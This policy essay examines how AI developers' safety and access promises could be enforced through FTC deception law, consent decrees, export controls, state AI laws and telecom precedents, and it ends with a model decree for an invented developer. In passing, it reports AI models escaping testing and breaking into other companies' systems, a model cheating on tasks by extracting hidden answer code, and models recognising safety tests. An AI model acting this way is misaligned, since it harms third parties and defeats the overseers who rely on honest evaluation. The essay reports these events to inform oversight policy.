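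An auditor's independence and competence are much harder to judge. The reported terms define neither, and they give the government no say in who gets the job. T-Mobile, by contrast, had to let the FCC object to its security assessor. The reports go to the company's directors, so the public may never learn that an auditor found a serious problem. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that the accord needs rules for the profession, partly to keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Without such rules, a developer could hire the least demanding firm and still keep its promise.

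### When a broken promise is deception

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices. Under the FTC's long-standing test, a company deceives people if it says or omits something that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and that matters to their choices. The FTC does not need to prove that the company meant to mislead. It has already enforced voluntary promises by bringing many cases against companies that broke their own privacy policies.

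How well this would work for the White House accord depends on what a developer told its customers. If a developer advertised that an outside auditor had confirmed its controls when no audit had taken place, the FTC would probably win, because the developer would have made a false statement of fact to sell something. The FTC would have a weaker case if the developer signed the accord, never mentioned it to customers and never hired an auditor. The developer could argue that it made the promise to the president and that no customer relied on it. It could also argue that it had meant to keep the promise and later changed its mind, which would not make the original promise false. The FTC would need evidence that the developer never intended to comply, or that it let customers go on believing it had complied.

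The promise of "robust" controls would be the hardest to enforce. Even if a model escaped its testing environment and broke into another company's computers, the developer could still say that its controls were robust but imperfect. The FTC could win more easily if internal emails showed that engineers had called the controls inadequate while the sales team praised them.

Deception law also discourages detailed promises, because the FTC can compare a developer's conduct with exact safety thresholds it has published, but has almost nothing to compare it with if the developer says only that it takes safety seriously. A statute that specified what every developer must publish would remove the advantage of being vague.

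### The FTC investigation

The day after the accord, news broke that the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, calls it the first major US regulatory action since reports of rogue AI incidents. Trump had just listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC, as agencies that could pursue bad actors. The investigation had begun that summer and was not a response to the accord. The FTC also planned to question METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which relays reports by CBS News and ABC News.

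On October 14 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long. Curi reports that the demands seek records of security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. That combination suggests the FTC wants to compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

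On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, the same day the company was pitching its stock to investors. Individuals at other AI companies received similar demands, but the agency did not name them. Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably face disproportionate government scrutiny, and that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

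The FTC could close the investigation, sue or negotiate a consent order. It generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice, but it can fine one that violates an order, so the first order matters mainly because it makes a second offense expensive. A company selling stock to the public also has a reason to settle early, since investors dislike open investigations. In that respect, Anthropic is like a company waiting for merger approval.

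The FTC could also argue that the conduct was unfair. It would have to show that the conduct caused substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by the benefits. But a model that breaks into Hugging Face injures Hugging Face first, and the developer's customers may lose nothing. A claim that the developer misled its customers about safety would avoid this problem.

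### A strong order and a fragile one

The FTC's 2019 order against Facebook is the best guide to how demanding a settlement could be. In 2012 Facebook accepted an order requiring an outside assessor to check its privacy program every two years. An app developer then collected data on as many as 87 million users and passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. After the data had leaked, the assessor, the accounting firm PwC, still reported that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively in the two years to February 2017.

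The FTC accused Facebook of violating the 2012 order, and Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 percent of its 2018 revenue. The new order runs for 20 years and has several layers:

- Facebook's board must have an independent privacy committee, and chief executive Mark Zuckerberg alone cannot fire its members.
- Zuckerberg and the company's compliance officers must certify compliance every quarter, and each of them risks personal penalties for a false certification.
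- Facebook must review the privacy risks of every new product before launch and record its decisions.
- The assessor must gather its own evidence and may not rely mainly on what managers say. The FTC approves the choice of assessor and can remove it.

The last rule corrects the failure of the earlier assessments. It seems to have helped, because the assessor later found gaps in the privacy program. In 2023 the FTC cited those findings when it accused the company, by then called Meta, of falling short again. Two commissioners had voted against the 2019 settlement, partly because it left alone the advertising business that gave Facebook a reason to collect so much data. The Justice Department usually made the same kind of complaint about conduct remedies.

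A similar order for an AI developer could make the chief executive personally certify the safety program and require a written risk review before each release. It could also give an outside assessor the right to test models instead of reading policies. These requirements would be a legally binding counterpart to the accord's board committee and auditor, enforceable with fines.

The order against Rytr, a small company that sold an AI writing assistant, shows how quickly such protection can disappear. In 2024 the FTC alleged that one of Rytr's tools made it easy to post fake customer reviews, because it generated detailed claims that the user had never supplied. Rytr accepted a ban on selling any service that generated reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented, arguing that the FTC should not outlaw a tool because somebody might misuse it. In December 2025, with Ferguson as chairman,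 the FTC set the order aside. Trump had told the agency in his AI Action Plan to review orders that burdened AI innovation, and the FTC concluded that its own complaint had not described a violation of the law.

The reversal took about a year and did not need a judge's approval, because the FTC can reopen an administrative order when it decides that the facts, the law or the public interest require it. Under a consent decree, the government would at least have to persuade the court, although the D.C. Circuit held in its 1990 ruling on the Bell companies that judges should defer when the parties agree on a change.

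The Rytr order was probably easy to attack because the FTC had not shown that Rytr lied to anybody, and Ferguson's position was consistent from the start. An order based on a developer's own false statements about safety would be harder to attack in this way. But Ferguson's view of Rytr also suggests that the current FTC might punish a developer for misleading customers about its safeguards, but would be less likely to punish it for selling a powerful model with weak safeguards.

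### Pressure from the executive branch

Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which Ferguson co-chairs, announced in October 2026 that AI companies must immediately notify the government of incidents and fix them. According to Curi, it was responding to what officials called Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems. The mandate is stronger than the accord because it has a specific trigger, but a presidential task force normally cannot fine anyone itself. An agency such as the FTC would need to act under an existing law.

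Export controls offer the government a more direct way to restrain a new model. The Commerce Department can require a license to send a technology abroad, and can impose the requirement on a single company by letter, without a public rulemaking. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that covered the weights of the most powerful closed models, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. A license requirement can also restrict work inside the United States, because the law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export. A developer with many foreign researchers might have to deny them access to its own model until it received a license.

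This gives the government leverage, but Congress designed it to protect national security and foreign policy interests, not to judge whether a product is safe to sell at home. A letter to one company also skips the kind of public comment that the Tunney Act requires. An official could use such a letter against a dangerous model or against a developer that had annoyed the White House, and outsiders might not be able to tell which.

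The Commerce Department also runs the government's voluntary testing. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let what is now its Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine major models before release. The center can report problems but cannot block a release. A developer may still hesitate to refuse testing, because the same department decides on export licenses. Testing under that pressure may be useful, but a statute that defined the tests' purpose and the consequences of failing would better protect developers and the public.

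### What three states require by law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. A covered developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and must publish a report with each new frontier model it releases. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The act also protects employees who report serious risks.

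The law also makes the developer's own promises enforceable. A company that breaks its published framework can owe up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. The state does not have to show that any customer relied on the framework, whereas the FTC might have to. But the company writes the framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version with an explanation within 30 days. The maximum fine is also small for a company with at least $500 million in revenue, although a developer that broke several promises could be fined for each one.

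The events of 2026 exposed a gap in the definition of a critical safety incident. The definition covers loss of control over a model or theft of its weights, if either kills or injures someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside testing and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone might not meet any of these tests. The hacked company could still sue under other laws, and outsiders are trying to. Duball describes a class action in San Francisco that accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer fraud law in the Hugging Face break-in, and argues that the model's autonomy is no defense.

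New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and uses the same revenue threshold. Large developers must register with the state, publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and more for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. From 2028 it will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to do so. Developers that signed the White House accord have already promised to hire an outside auditor, so the new requirement should add little cost if they keep that promise.

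Congress could override all three laws with a federal statute and has considered doing so more than once. For now, a developer that ignored its own safety framework would face more risk from California than from the federal government, even though the signing took place at the White House.

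## Which telecom mechanisms fit access, transparency and safety duties for AI

New laws in California, New York and Illinois specify what frontier developers must publish and report, but do not require them to serve competitors fairly. An antitrust decree can protect competitors, but a court cannot add safety rules to it just because the government wants them.

### What an antitrust decree can contain

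The limits on what a consent decree may contain come from *Firefighters v. Cleveland*, a 1986 U.S. Supreme Court case. Cleveland had settled a job discrimination suit by agreeing to race-conscious promotions in its fire department. The firefighters' union, which had joined the case, objected that no judge could have ordered those promotions after a trial. The Court upheld the settlement because a decree draws part of its force from the parties' consent, so it may go further than a judge could after a trial. But a decree must resolve a dispute that the court has power to hear, come "within the general scope of the case made by the pleadings", and further the aims of the law behind the complaint.

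Suppose the Justice Department accuses a developer of giving its own coding assistant better model service than competing assistants get. A rule requiring equal service easily fits that complaint, as does a log of response times, which helps someone check compliance. A security standard for the competitors who get access also fits because it makes sharing workable, and Google's search judgment includes one. A ban on releasing any model that has not passed a bioweapons test does not fit, because the complaint is about competition and the ban would not restore it.

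The government can get around this by adding claims to its complaint. State attorneys general enforce consumer protection law as well as antitrust law. If their complaint also plausibly accused the developer of misleading customers about its safeguards, a decree could include clauses on testing and reporting.

The ruling limits a decree's use for safety in two other ways. When a judge changes a decree over one side's objection, the new terms must be consistent with the underlying statute, so a judge who learned of a new danger after the decree took effect would have little freedom to add a duty the developer opposed. And a decree binds only those who agreed to it, so it would not cover a dangerous model from another developer.

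A decree's wording also has to be exact. The Court quoted its earlier view that "the decree itself cannot be said to have a purpose", because the two sides have opposed purposes and the text records their bargain. If a decree requires only "reasonable safeguards", the government should not expect a judge to add more specific duties.

### Whether any developer has lasting market power

A monopoly case needs a company with lasting market power, and no single AI model seems to hold such power for long. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked models sold on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software companies buy API access and can switch models by changing one line of text. A typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and had about 4 percent of its original share left after a year.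 Newer models from other developers took about four fifths of what it lost.

A developer would make these figures central to its defense, but they describe models, and an antitrust case is about companies. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the capability a developer carries from one model to the next loses only about 40 to 50 percent of its value a year, compared with 96 percent for a single model. Revenue on OpenRouter also grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year, so a model could lose nearly all its share and still earn about as much as before. OpenRouter's customers can also leave most easily. The data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts, which probably switch more slowly. Even on OpenRouter, models used for translation did not lose share over time.

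Market shares support the same conclusion as the turnover figures, though less strongly. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) puts Anthropic at 32 percent of large companies' API use in April 2026, OpenAI at 25 percent and Google at 20 percent. American courts rarely find monopoly power in a company with less than half of a market. The ranking can also change quickly, since Anthropic had only about 12 percent in 2023. The best candidate for a case is the narrower market for AI programming tools, where Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had 54 percent and several of its competitors run on Anthropic's API.

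The layers beneath the models may be a better target. Competing models can depend on the same cloud company, chip supplier or distribution platform, so Marciniak (2026) warns in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that customers can have many models to choose from while a few companies control what those models run on.

In 2001 the FCC imposed an access duty on AOL, making it open its instant messaging service to competitors as a condition of buying Time Warner. Nuechterlein and Shelanski recount that the agency lifted the condition two years later because many people were using several messaging services at once, and because it thought the condition might have deterred AOL from launching better features. Many AI customers likewise use several models. But people who can switch may not do so, as Google's search monopoly showed, and Nuechterlein and Shelanski accept this.

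Litigation is slow. The Justice Department's 2020 complaint about Google search did not mention AI, yet by 2025 AI was one of the judge's reasons for rejecting the harsher remedies, as the law firm WSGR points out. On present evidence, a claim that a developer monopolizes AI models in general would probably fail. A case about coding tools or a merger would have a better chance.

### The cases side by side

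| Case | Leverage | Duty | Measure | Monitor | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kingsbury Commitment | Antitrust suit, threat of public ownership | Stop buying rivals, connect their calls | None, later telephones traded | Attorney General | 1913–1921 | Bell kept buying rivals |
| 1956 decree | Antitrust suit | License patents, stay out of other markets | Royalty of zero on old patents | Justice Department | 1956–1982 | More invention, but not in telephones |
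| Part 68 | Regulator's control of tariffs | Let customers attach equipment | Electrical limits | FCC, later private certifiers too | From 1975 | Open market after long delay |
| Computer II | FCC rules | Sell lines to all, separate the data unit | Same published terms | FCC and competitors | From 1980, separation dropped after 1986 | Data services grew, cause disputed |
| 1982 decree | Trial almost over | Give up local companies, equal access | Digits dialed, connection quality | Judge Greene | 1984–1996 | Competition in long distance, slow waivers |
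| New York long distance | Entry into a new market | Open the local network | 152 monthly figures | State commission | From 1999 | Working order systems, brief household competition |
| AOL messaging | Merger approval | Connect rival services | Whether rivals could connect | FCC | 2001–2003 | Lifted as unnecessary |
| Openreach | Threat of a forced sale | Same inputs for BT and rivals | Same price, timing and systems | Board inside BT, Ofcom | 2005–2017, then new commitments | Millions of leased lines, uneven service |
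| Comcast–NBCUniversal | Merger approval | License channels, carry rival news | Arbitrated price, channel position | Arbitrators, FCC | 2011–2018 | Little arbitration, one 27-month dispute |
| T-Mobile–Sprint | Merger approval | Help Dish build a network | Population covered | Trustee, FCC | Seven years | Targets met, network abandoned |
| T-Mobile data security | Investigation of breaches | Run a security program | Spending, assessor's findings | Assessor paid by T-Mobile | 2024–2027 | Reports confidential |
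| Microsoft | Court finding of monopoly | License protocols | Software built from the documents | Three experts | 2002–2011 | Good documents, late, few users |
| Google search | Court finding of monopoly | Share data and search results | Parity with other licensees | Five experts | Six years from 2025 | No access for rivals expected before late 2026 |
| OpenAI memorandum | Power to oppose a reorganization | Nonprofit control, safety committee | Board seats, annual report | California attorney general | Until both sides end it | Little is public |

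For an AI decree, the "measure" column matters most. In New York, competitors could monitor compliance by comparing their own service with Bell Atlantic's, without anyone having to hire them. Dish's coverage targets were just as easy to check but measured the wrong thing.

### Equal access to a model API

The closest thing to an access order for AI so far came from Italy. Meta changed WhatsApp's business terms in a way that allegedly shut out competing chatbots. The Italian competition authority took up the complaint in November 2025 and banned the terms in December, according to WSGR. A ban on exclusion is fairly easy to enforce because anyone can see whether a chatbot is on WhatsApp, but a duty to give competitors access of equal quality is harder to enforce.

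Besanson and Celani (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, an essay that shares its main title with Besanson's later paper, propose three duties for developers that competing products depend on:

- **Equal quality.** The developer may not give its own products materially better service than it gives similar outside customers.
- **Disclosed routing.** When an AI assistant chooses a tool or service for a user, the developer records which ones were eligible, which one the assistant chose, and whether a commercial deal affected the choice.
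- **Fair terms.** Similar customers get fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms, with quick arbitration of disputes.

The telephone record suggests that requirements for fair terms, routing records and equal quality will not work equally well for AI. Fair terms will cause the most trouble, for the same reason that the price of a leased copper wire did. Routing records are easy to keep and would play a similar role to the employee whom Bell's competitors could station beside the operator in 1914. They would expose a commercial deal behind a routing choice, though people would still argue about whether the rejected tool was better. Equal quality is the most promising requirement because an auditor can measure it.

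Besanson asks when a developer would want to serve competitors badly, and answers with a formula for the gap between the quality it gives itself and the quality it gives them:

$$\text{gap}=\frac{1}{\gamma}\left\{\alpha\,m\,s_U\left[(1-s_U)+s\right]-\frac{p\rho\eta}{q}\right\}$$

The first term is what the developer's own product gains from the difference in service. It grows with α, the part of a product's quality that comes from the model, and with m, the profit margin on the developer's product. The developer's product has a market share of $s_U$ and each competitor has $s$. The second term is the API revenue the developer loses when competitors leave. It depends on the API price (p), the chance that a competitor enters (ρ), how strongly entry responds to service (η), and the quality that competitors get (q). The cost parameter γ equals 1.

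A developer that earns most of its money from its API has more to lose by driving customers away. By Besanson's figures, Anthropic got about 80 percent of its revenue from its API and business customers, while OpenAI got about 66 percent from ChatGPT subscriptions.

However, the numbers calculated from the formula are not reliable. For Google, the paper sets α at 0.8, m at 0.4 and the number of competitors at 20, and it reports a gap of 0.27. With those values, the first term is largest when Google has half the market and each competitor has 2.5 percent, which gives 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.525 = 0.084. The gap cannot exceed 0.084, even before subtracting the lost API revenue. Besanson also wants regulators to act only after a gap has been measured, but counts Google and OpenAI as meeting that condition while noting that nobody had systematically measured such gaps.

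Halden, an imaginary developer, sells API access and a coding product called Halden Code. For a week, an auditor sends 2,000 programming requests through Halden Code and the same 2,000 through an ordinary API account. The average response time is 20.0 seconds for Halden Code, with a standard deviation of 12 seconds, and 21.5 seconds for the API. New York's modified z-score is −1.5 ÷ (12 × √(1/2,000 + 1/2,000)), or about −3.95. That is far below the −1.645 threshold, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the API's slower responses.

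Besanson and Celani would treat the gap as big enough to flag if it is above 15 percent and lasts over a rolling week, looking at the slowest responses and at refused requests.

| Measure | Halden Code | API | Gap | Over 15 percent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response time | 20.0 seconds | 21.5 seconds | 7.5% | No |
| Time within which 95 percent of responses finish | 45 seconds | 54 seconds | 20% | Yes |
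| Single steps done correctly | 99.5% | 99.0% | 0.5% | No |
| 40-step jobs done correctly | 82% | 67% | 18% | Yes |

The last two rows describe the same difference. A coding assistant often works through dozens of steps on its own. If one wrong step ruins a job and errors are independent, a 40-step job succeeds 82 percent of the time in Halden Code (0.995⁴⁰) and 67 percent through the API (0.99⁴⁰). A tolerance that looks strict for single requests could allow a gap that would send most customers to Halden Code, so the auditor should test whole jobs.

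The test has two weaknesses. First, Halden Code has its own instructions, caches and tools, and some of its advantage will come from ordinary good engineering. Besanson suggests giving both routes the same instructions but leaving in any tools that only the developer's product can use, since privileged access to tools may itself be the discrimination. The auditor would have to defend each choice about what to equalize. Second, Halden could learn to recognize the auditor's account and serve it well. Competitors' records would help check for this.

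Even an accurately measured decline in a model's performance can have an innocent explanation. Early in 2026, developers complained that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had become worse, and some suspected that the company had moved computing power to other projects. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. Besanson observes that a capacity shortage and sabotage would look much the same from outside. An auditor with access only to the API cannot settle such a dispute, so someone has to inspect the developer's internal operations.

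### What a committee could inspect and what it should keep secret

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, has spent 2026 finding out how much developers will let outsiders see. Its terms have varied a great deal:

- In June, it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what it published.
- On October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reviewed Anthropic's account of how likely its models were to cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing.
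- Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic announced much deeper access for six METR staff. They would use almost the same internal tools as its own risk team, with company hardware and desks, and Anthropic would have no veto over their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

Deeper access did not lead to fuller publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the study, Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

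That is a good reason, because the details would help competitors catch up and might help a careless one build something dangerous. But a company would give the same reason if the evidence were embarrassing, and readers cannot tell which is the case. METR therefore negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether the conclusions depended on the redacted material. It also listed, in general terms, the important evidence it could not discuss. Its earlier study of four developers, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), included a similar statement.

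A decree could turn this into an enforceable rule. It would let the committee see the code that decides whose requests run first, the routing records, the complaints, the incident log and the developer's internal tests. It would keep training methods, model weights, customers' data and working attack techniques secret from the public and competitors, but not from the judge. The judge could read a disputed passage privately and decide whether to publish it, whereas METR has nobody to appeal to if Anthropic redacts too much.

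The committee should also inspect the developer's unreleased models. Anthropic's August report covers an unreleased system, Model 2, and several break-ins during the summer of 2026 happened in training or testing. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that periodic reviews of a whole company look much more promising than reviews of one model at its public launch. The technical committee in the Google search case already reports on a schedule, so this part of the design needs little change.

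An antitrust decree would support these measures only as far as they help verify compliance with the antitrust duties. The incident log and the internal safety tests would need the deception claim or a statute as their legal basis.

### Why safety duties are harder to enforce

Bell Atlantic's lost orders drew many complaints from competitors, but a failed AI safeguard may draw none. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that the classifiers it uses to screen requests for dangerous content had a gap in their coverage of known chemical and biological weapons for eleven months. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, reports that the company had not noticed the gap earlier. Outsiders could not easily have found it, and anyone who exploited it had good reason to keep quiet.

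This difference is only partial. When a model breaks into another company, the victim can complain, as Hugging Face could. The failures that go unreported are those in which a model gives a customer help it should have refused.

Inspectors can partly make up for the lack of witnesses by creating test cases. Suppose a committee sent 50 forbidden requests a day through ordinary accounts, and a working filter blocked 95 percent of them, about 47 or 48. If a fault cut the rate to 70 percent, the filter would block only about 35, and the committee would notice on the first day. This method finds only failures that the testers think to look for, but it would have had a good chance of finding an eleven-month gap much sooner.

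The other difference is that there is no agreed way to measure safety. New York's regulators and Bell Atlantic argued about statistical thresholds, but they agreed on what a late order was. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that developers do not make standardized safety claims that an auditor could check. It is also hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only better at passing safety tests, a problem that does not arise with telephones, which behave the same way in a laboratory as in a home. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a related limitation, that the company's models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

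METR's reviews of Anthropic are an example. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as low. Jurkovic and colleagues thought that was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

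METR and Anthropic disagreed about an early-warning threshold for automated research that Anthropic had written. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covered Anthropic's February report, concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

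If a decree had ordered Anthropic to keep catastrophic risk low, Anthropic would have complied by both its own estimate and METR's, even though METR thought Anthropic's evidence was far from adequate. If the decree had instead forbidden crossing the early-warning threshold, a judge would have had to choose between two groups of experts who had examined much the same models.

Even a model's raw ability can be hard to measure. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the result depended heavily on how METR counted the model's cheating. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

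A decree should therefore order specific actions rather than set a level of risk. A court can establish whether a developer ran a test, how much of its AI agents' activity it monitored, how many planted violations it caught and how quickly staff responded. None of this proves that a model is safe, but a developer that scored badly would have no good reason to claim its model was safe.

### A model decree for an invented developer

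Halden agrees to buy the company behind a popular code editor. The Justice Department and several states sue, and Halden settles. The plaintiffs alleged that the merger would give Halden a stronger reason to favor Halden Code over competing assistants, which also rely on Halden's API. The states also alleged that Halden misled customers about how well it tests its safeguards.

In the table, "tried" means a court or regulator has used essentially the same clause, "adapted" means the clause is an older one changed to fit AI, and "untested" means the telephone and software cases contain no close precedent.

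| Clause | Status | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Halden Code uses the same API as outside customers, with the same model versions on the same day and the same place in the queue. | Adapted from Openreach | Halden trains its models on Halden Code's own tools, so they work best there. |
| 2. Each month an auditor runs identical coding jobs through both routes. A gap fails if it is statistically significant and above 5 percent on whole jobs. | Adapted from New York | Halden recognizes the test traffic and serves it better. |
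| 3. After a failed test, competitors' bills fall automatically, and the credit doubles with each further failure in a row. | Tried in New York | Halden gains more from winning customers than it pays in credits. |
| 4. Halden Code's team cannot see API customers' traffic. Security staff on an approved list can. | Tried at BT | The traffic reaches Halden Code indirectly, through the training of the next model. |
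| 5. When Halden's assistant chooses a tool for a user, Halden records the options and any commercial deal behind the choice. | Untested | Nobody agrees on which tool was better. |
| 6. Halden may restrict a dangerous model to approved customers under published security standards that also bind its own teams. An outside reviewer decides appeals within 21 days. | Adapted from Part 68 and the Google search judgment | The reviewer approves a customer who later leaks or misuses the model. |
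| 7. A five-member technical committee inspects code, records and unreleased models. The judge settles disputes over redactions and can read the committee's reports as evidence. | Adapted from the Google search judgment | The committee takes most of a year to start work. |
| 8. The committee sends forbidden requests without warning and reports what share Halden blocks and how quickly staff respond. | Untested | Halden tunes its filters to the tests. |
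| 9. Halden reports serious safety incidents to the states within 72 hours. | Tried in state AI law, with differing deadlines | Halden does not notice the incident. |
| 10. Halden may suspend any customer at once for safety reasons, but must give the committee its evidence within a day. | Adapted from BT's security exemption | Halden describes a commercial dispute as a safety problem. |
| 11. The decree lasts three years. Clauses 1 to 6 continue only if the government shows that competing assistants still depend on Halden. | Adapted from Judge Greene's limit on electronic publishing | The officials who must ask for renewal have lost interest. |

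Clauses 8 and 9 depend on the states' deception claim. If the Justice Department sued alone over the merger, the clauses would have little to do with its complaint, and Halden could reasonably refuse them.

Clause 4 is weaker than it looks. In November 2025 the Justice Department settled with RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents. The settlement bars the software from using competitors' sensitive data while it runs, but lets RealPage train its models on landlords' older private data, WSGR reports. The states that had sued alongside the department did not sign. A strict rule for Halden would ban training on API customers' traffic without their permission, and Halden would strongly oppose it.

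The 5 percent limit in clause 2 is a judgment call. Besanson's paper suggests a tolerance of 10 to 15 percent, but presents it as a policy suggestion, not a result of the model. A tighter limit makes sense for whole jobs because small errors have already compounded. If the limit proved too tight, Halden might hold back improvements to its own product to avoid failing the test.

### When the duties conflict

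Clause 1 requires Halden to give competitors every model that Halden Code uses, on the same day. Suppose a new model is very good at both writing software and breaking into it. Halden would have to give the model to every competing assistant or keep it out of Halden Code. This restriction is useful, because a company that thinks a model is too dangerous for its competitors' customers should also worry about giving it to its own. But the clause could also lead Halden to release the model too widely, since holding it back would cost Halden sales.

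Clause 6 is meant to relieve that pressure. Besanson suggests similar conditions for restricted models, under which the developer would publish its reasons, admit everyone with a comparable legitimate need, and state what would allow a wider release. Besanson judged that Anthropic met these conditions in April 2026, when about twelve partners, including its competitors Google and Microsoft, had access to an early version of Claude Mythos. Besanson estimates that the yearly net effect of such restrictions in cybersecurity is between a $5 billion loss and a $5 billion gain. This estimate is rough and leaves unclear whether the restrictions do more good than harm.

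Giving inspectors access causes a smaller version of the same problem, because each additional person who knows how Halden trains its models makes a leak more likely.

Safety rules can also protect large developers from smaller competitors. If testing, audits and reports cost $20 million a year, a developer with $5 billion in revenue spends 0.4 percent of it on them, while one with $100 million spends 20 percent. The state laws avoid much of this problem by using revenue thresholds, but they miss small developers with dangerous models. Large developers may also prefer one lenient national rule to several strict state ones. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that was stronger in some ways than one already in circulation, but doubts that it was better than passing nothing because it would have overridden so much state law.

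A disputed safety restriction should usually stay in place until the reviewer decides. The delay would favor Halden, so if the reviewer found that Halden had no adequate safety reason, Halden could be required to give the competitor credits for every day of the refusal, at a rate high enough to cancel its gain. Halden would then owe credits even for honest mistakes, so the reviewer would need to charge less for a reasonable error than for a pretext. Telling the two apart would require access to Halden's internal messages as well as its code.
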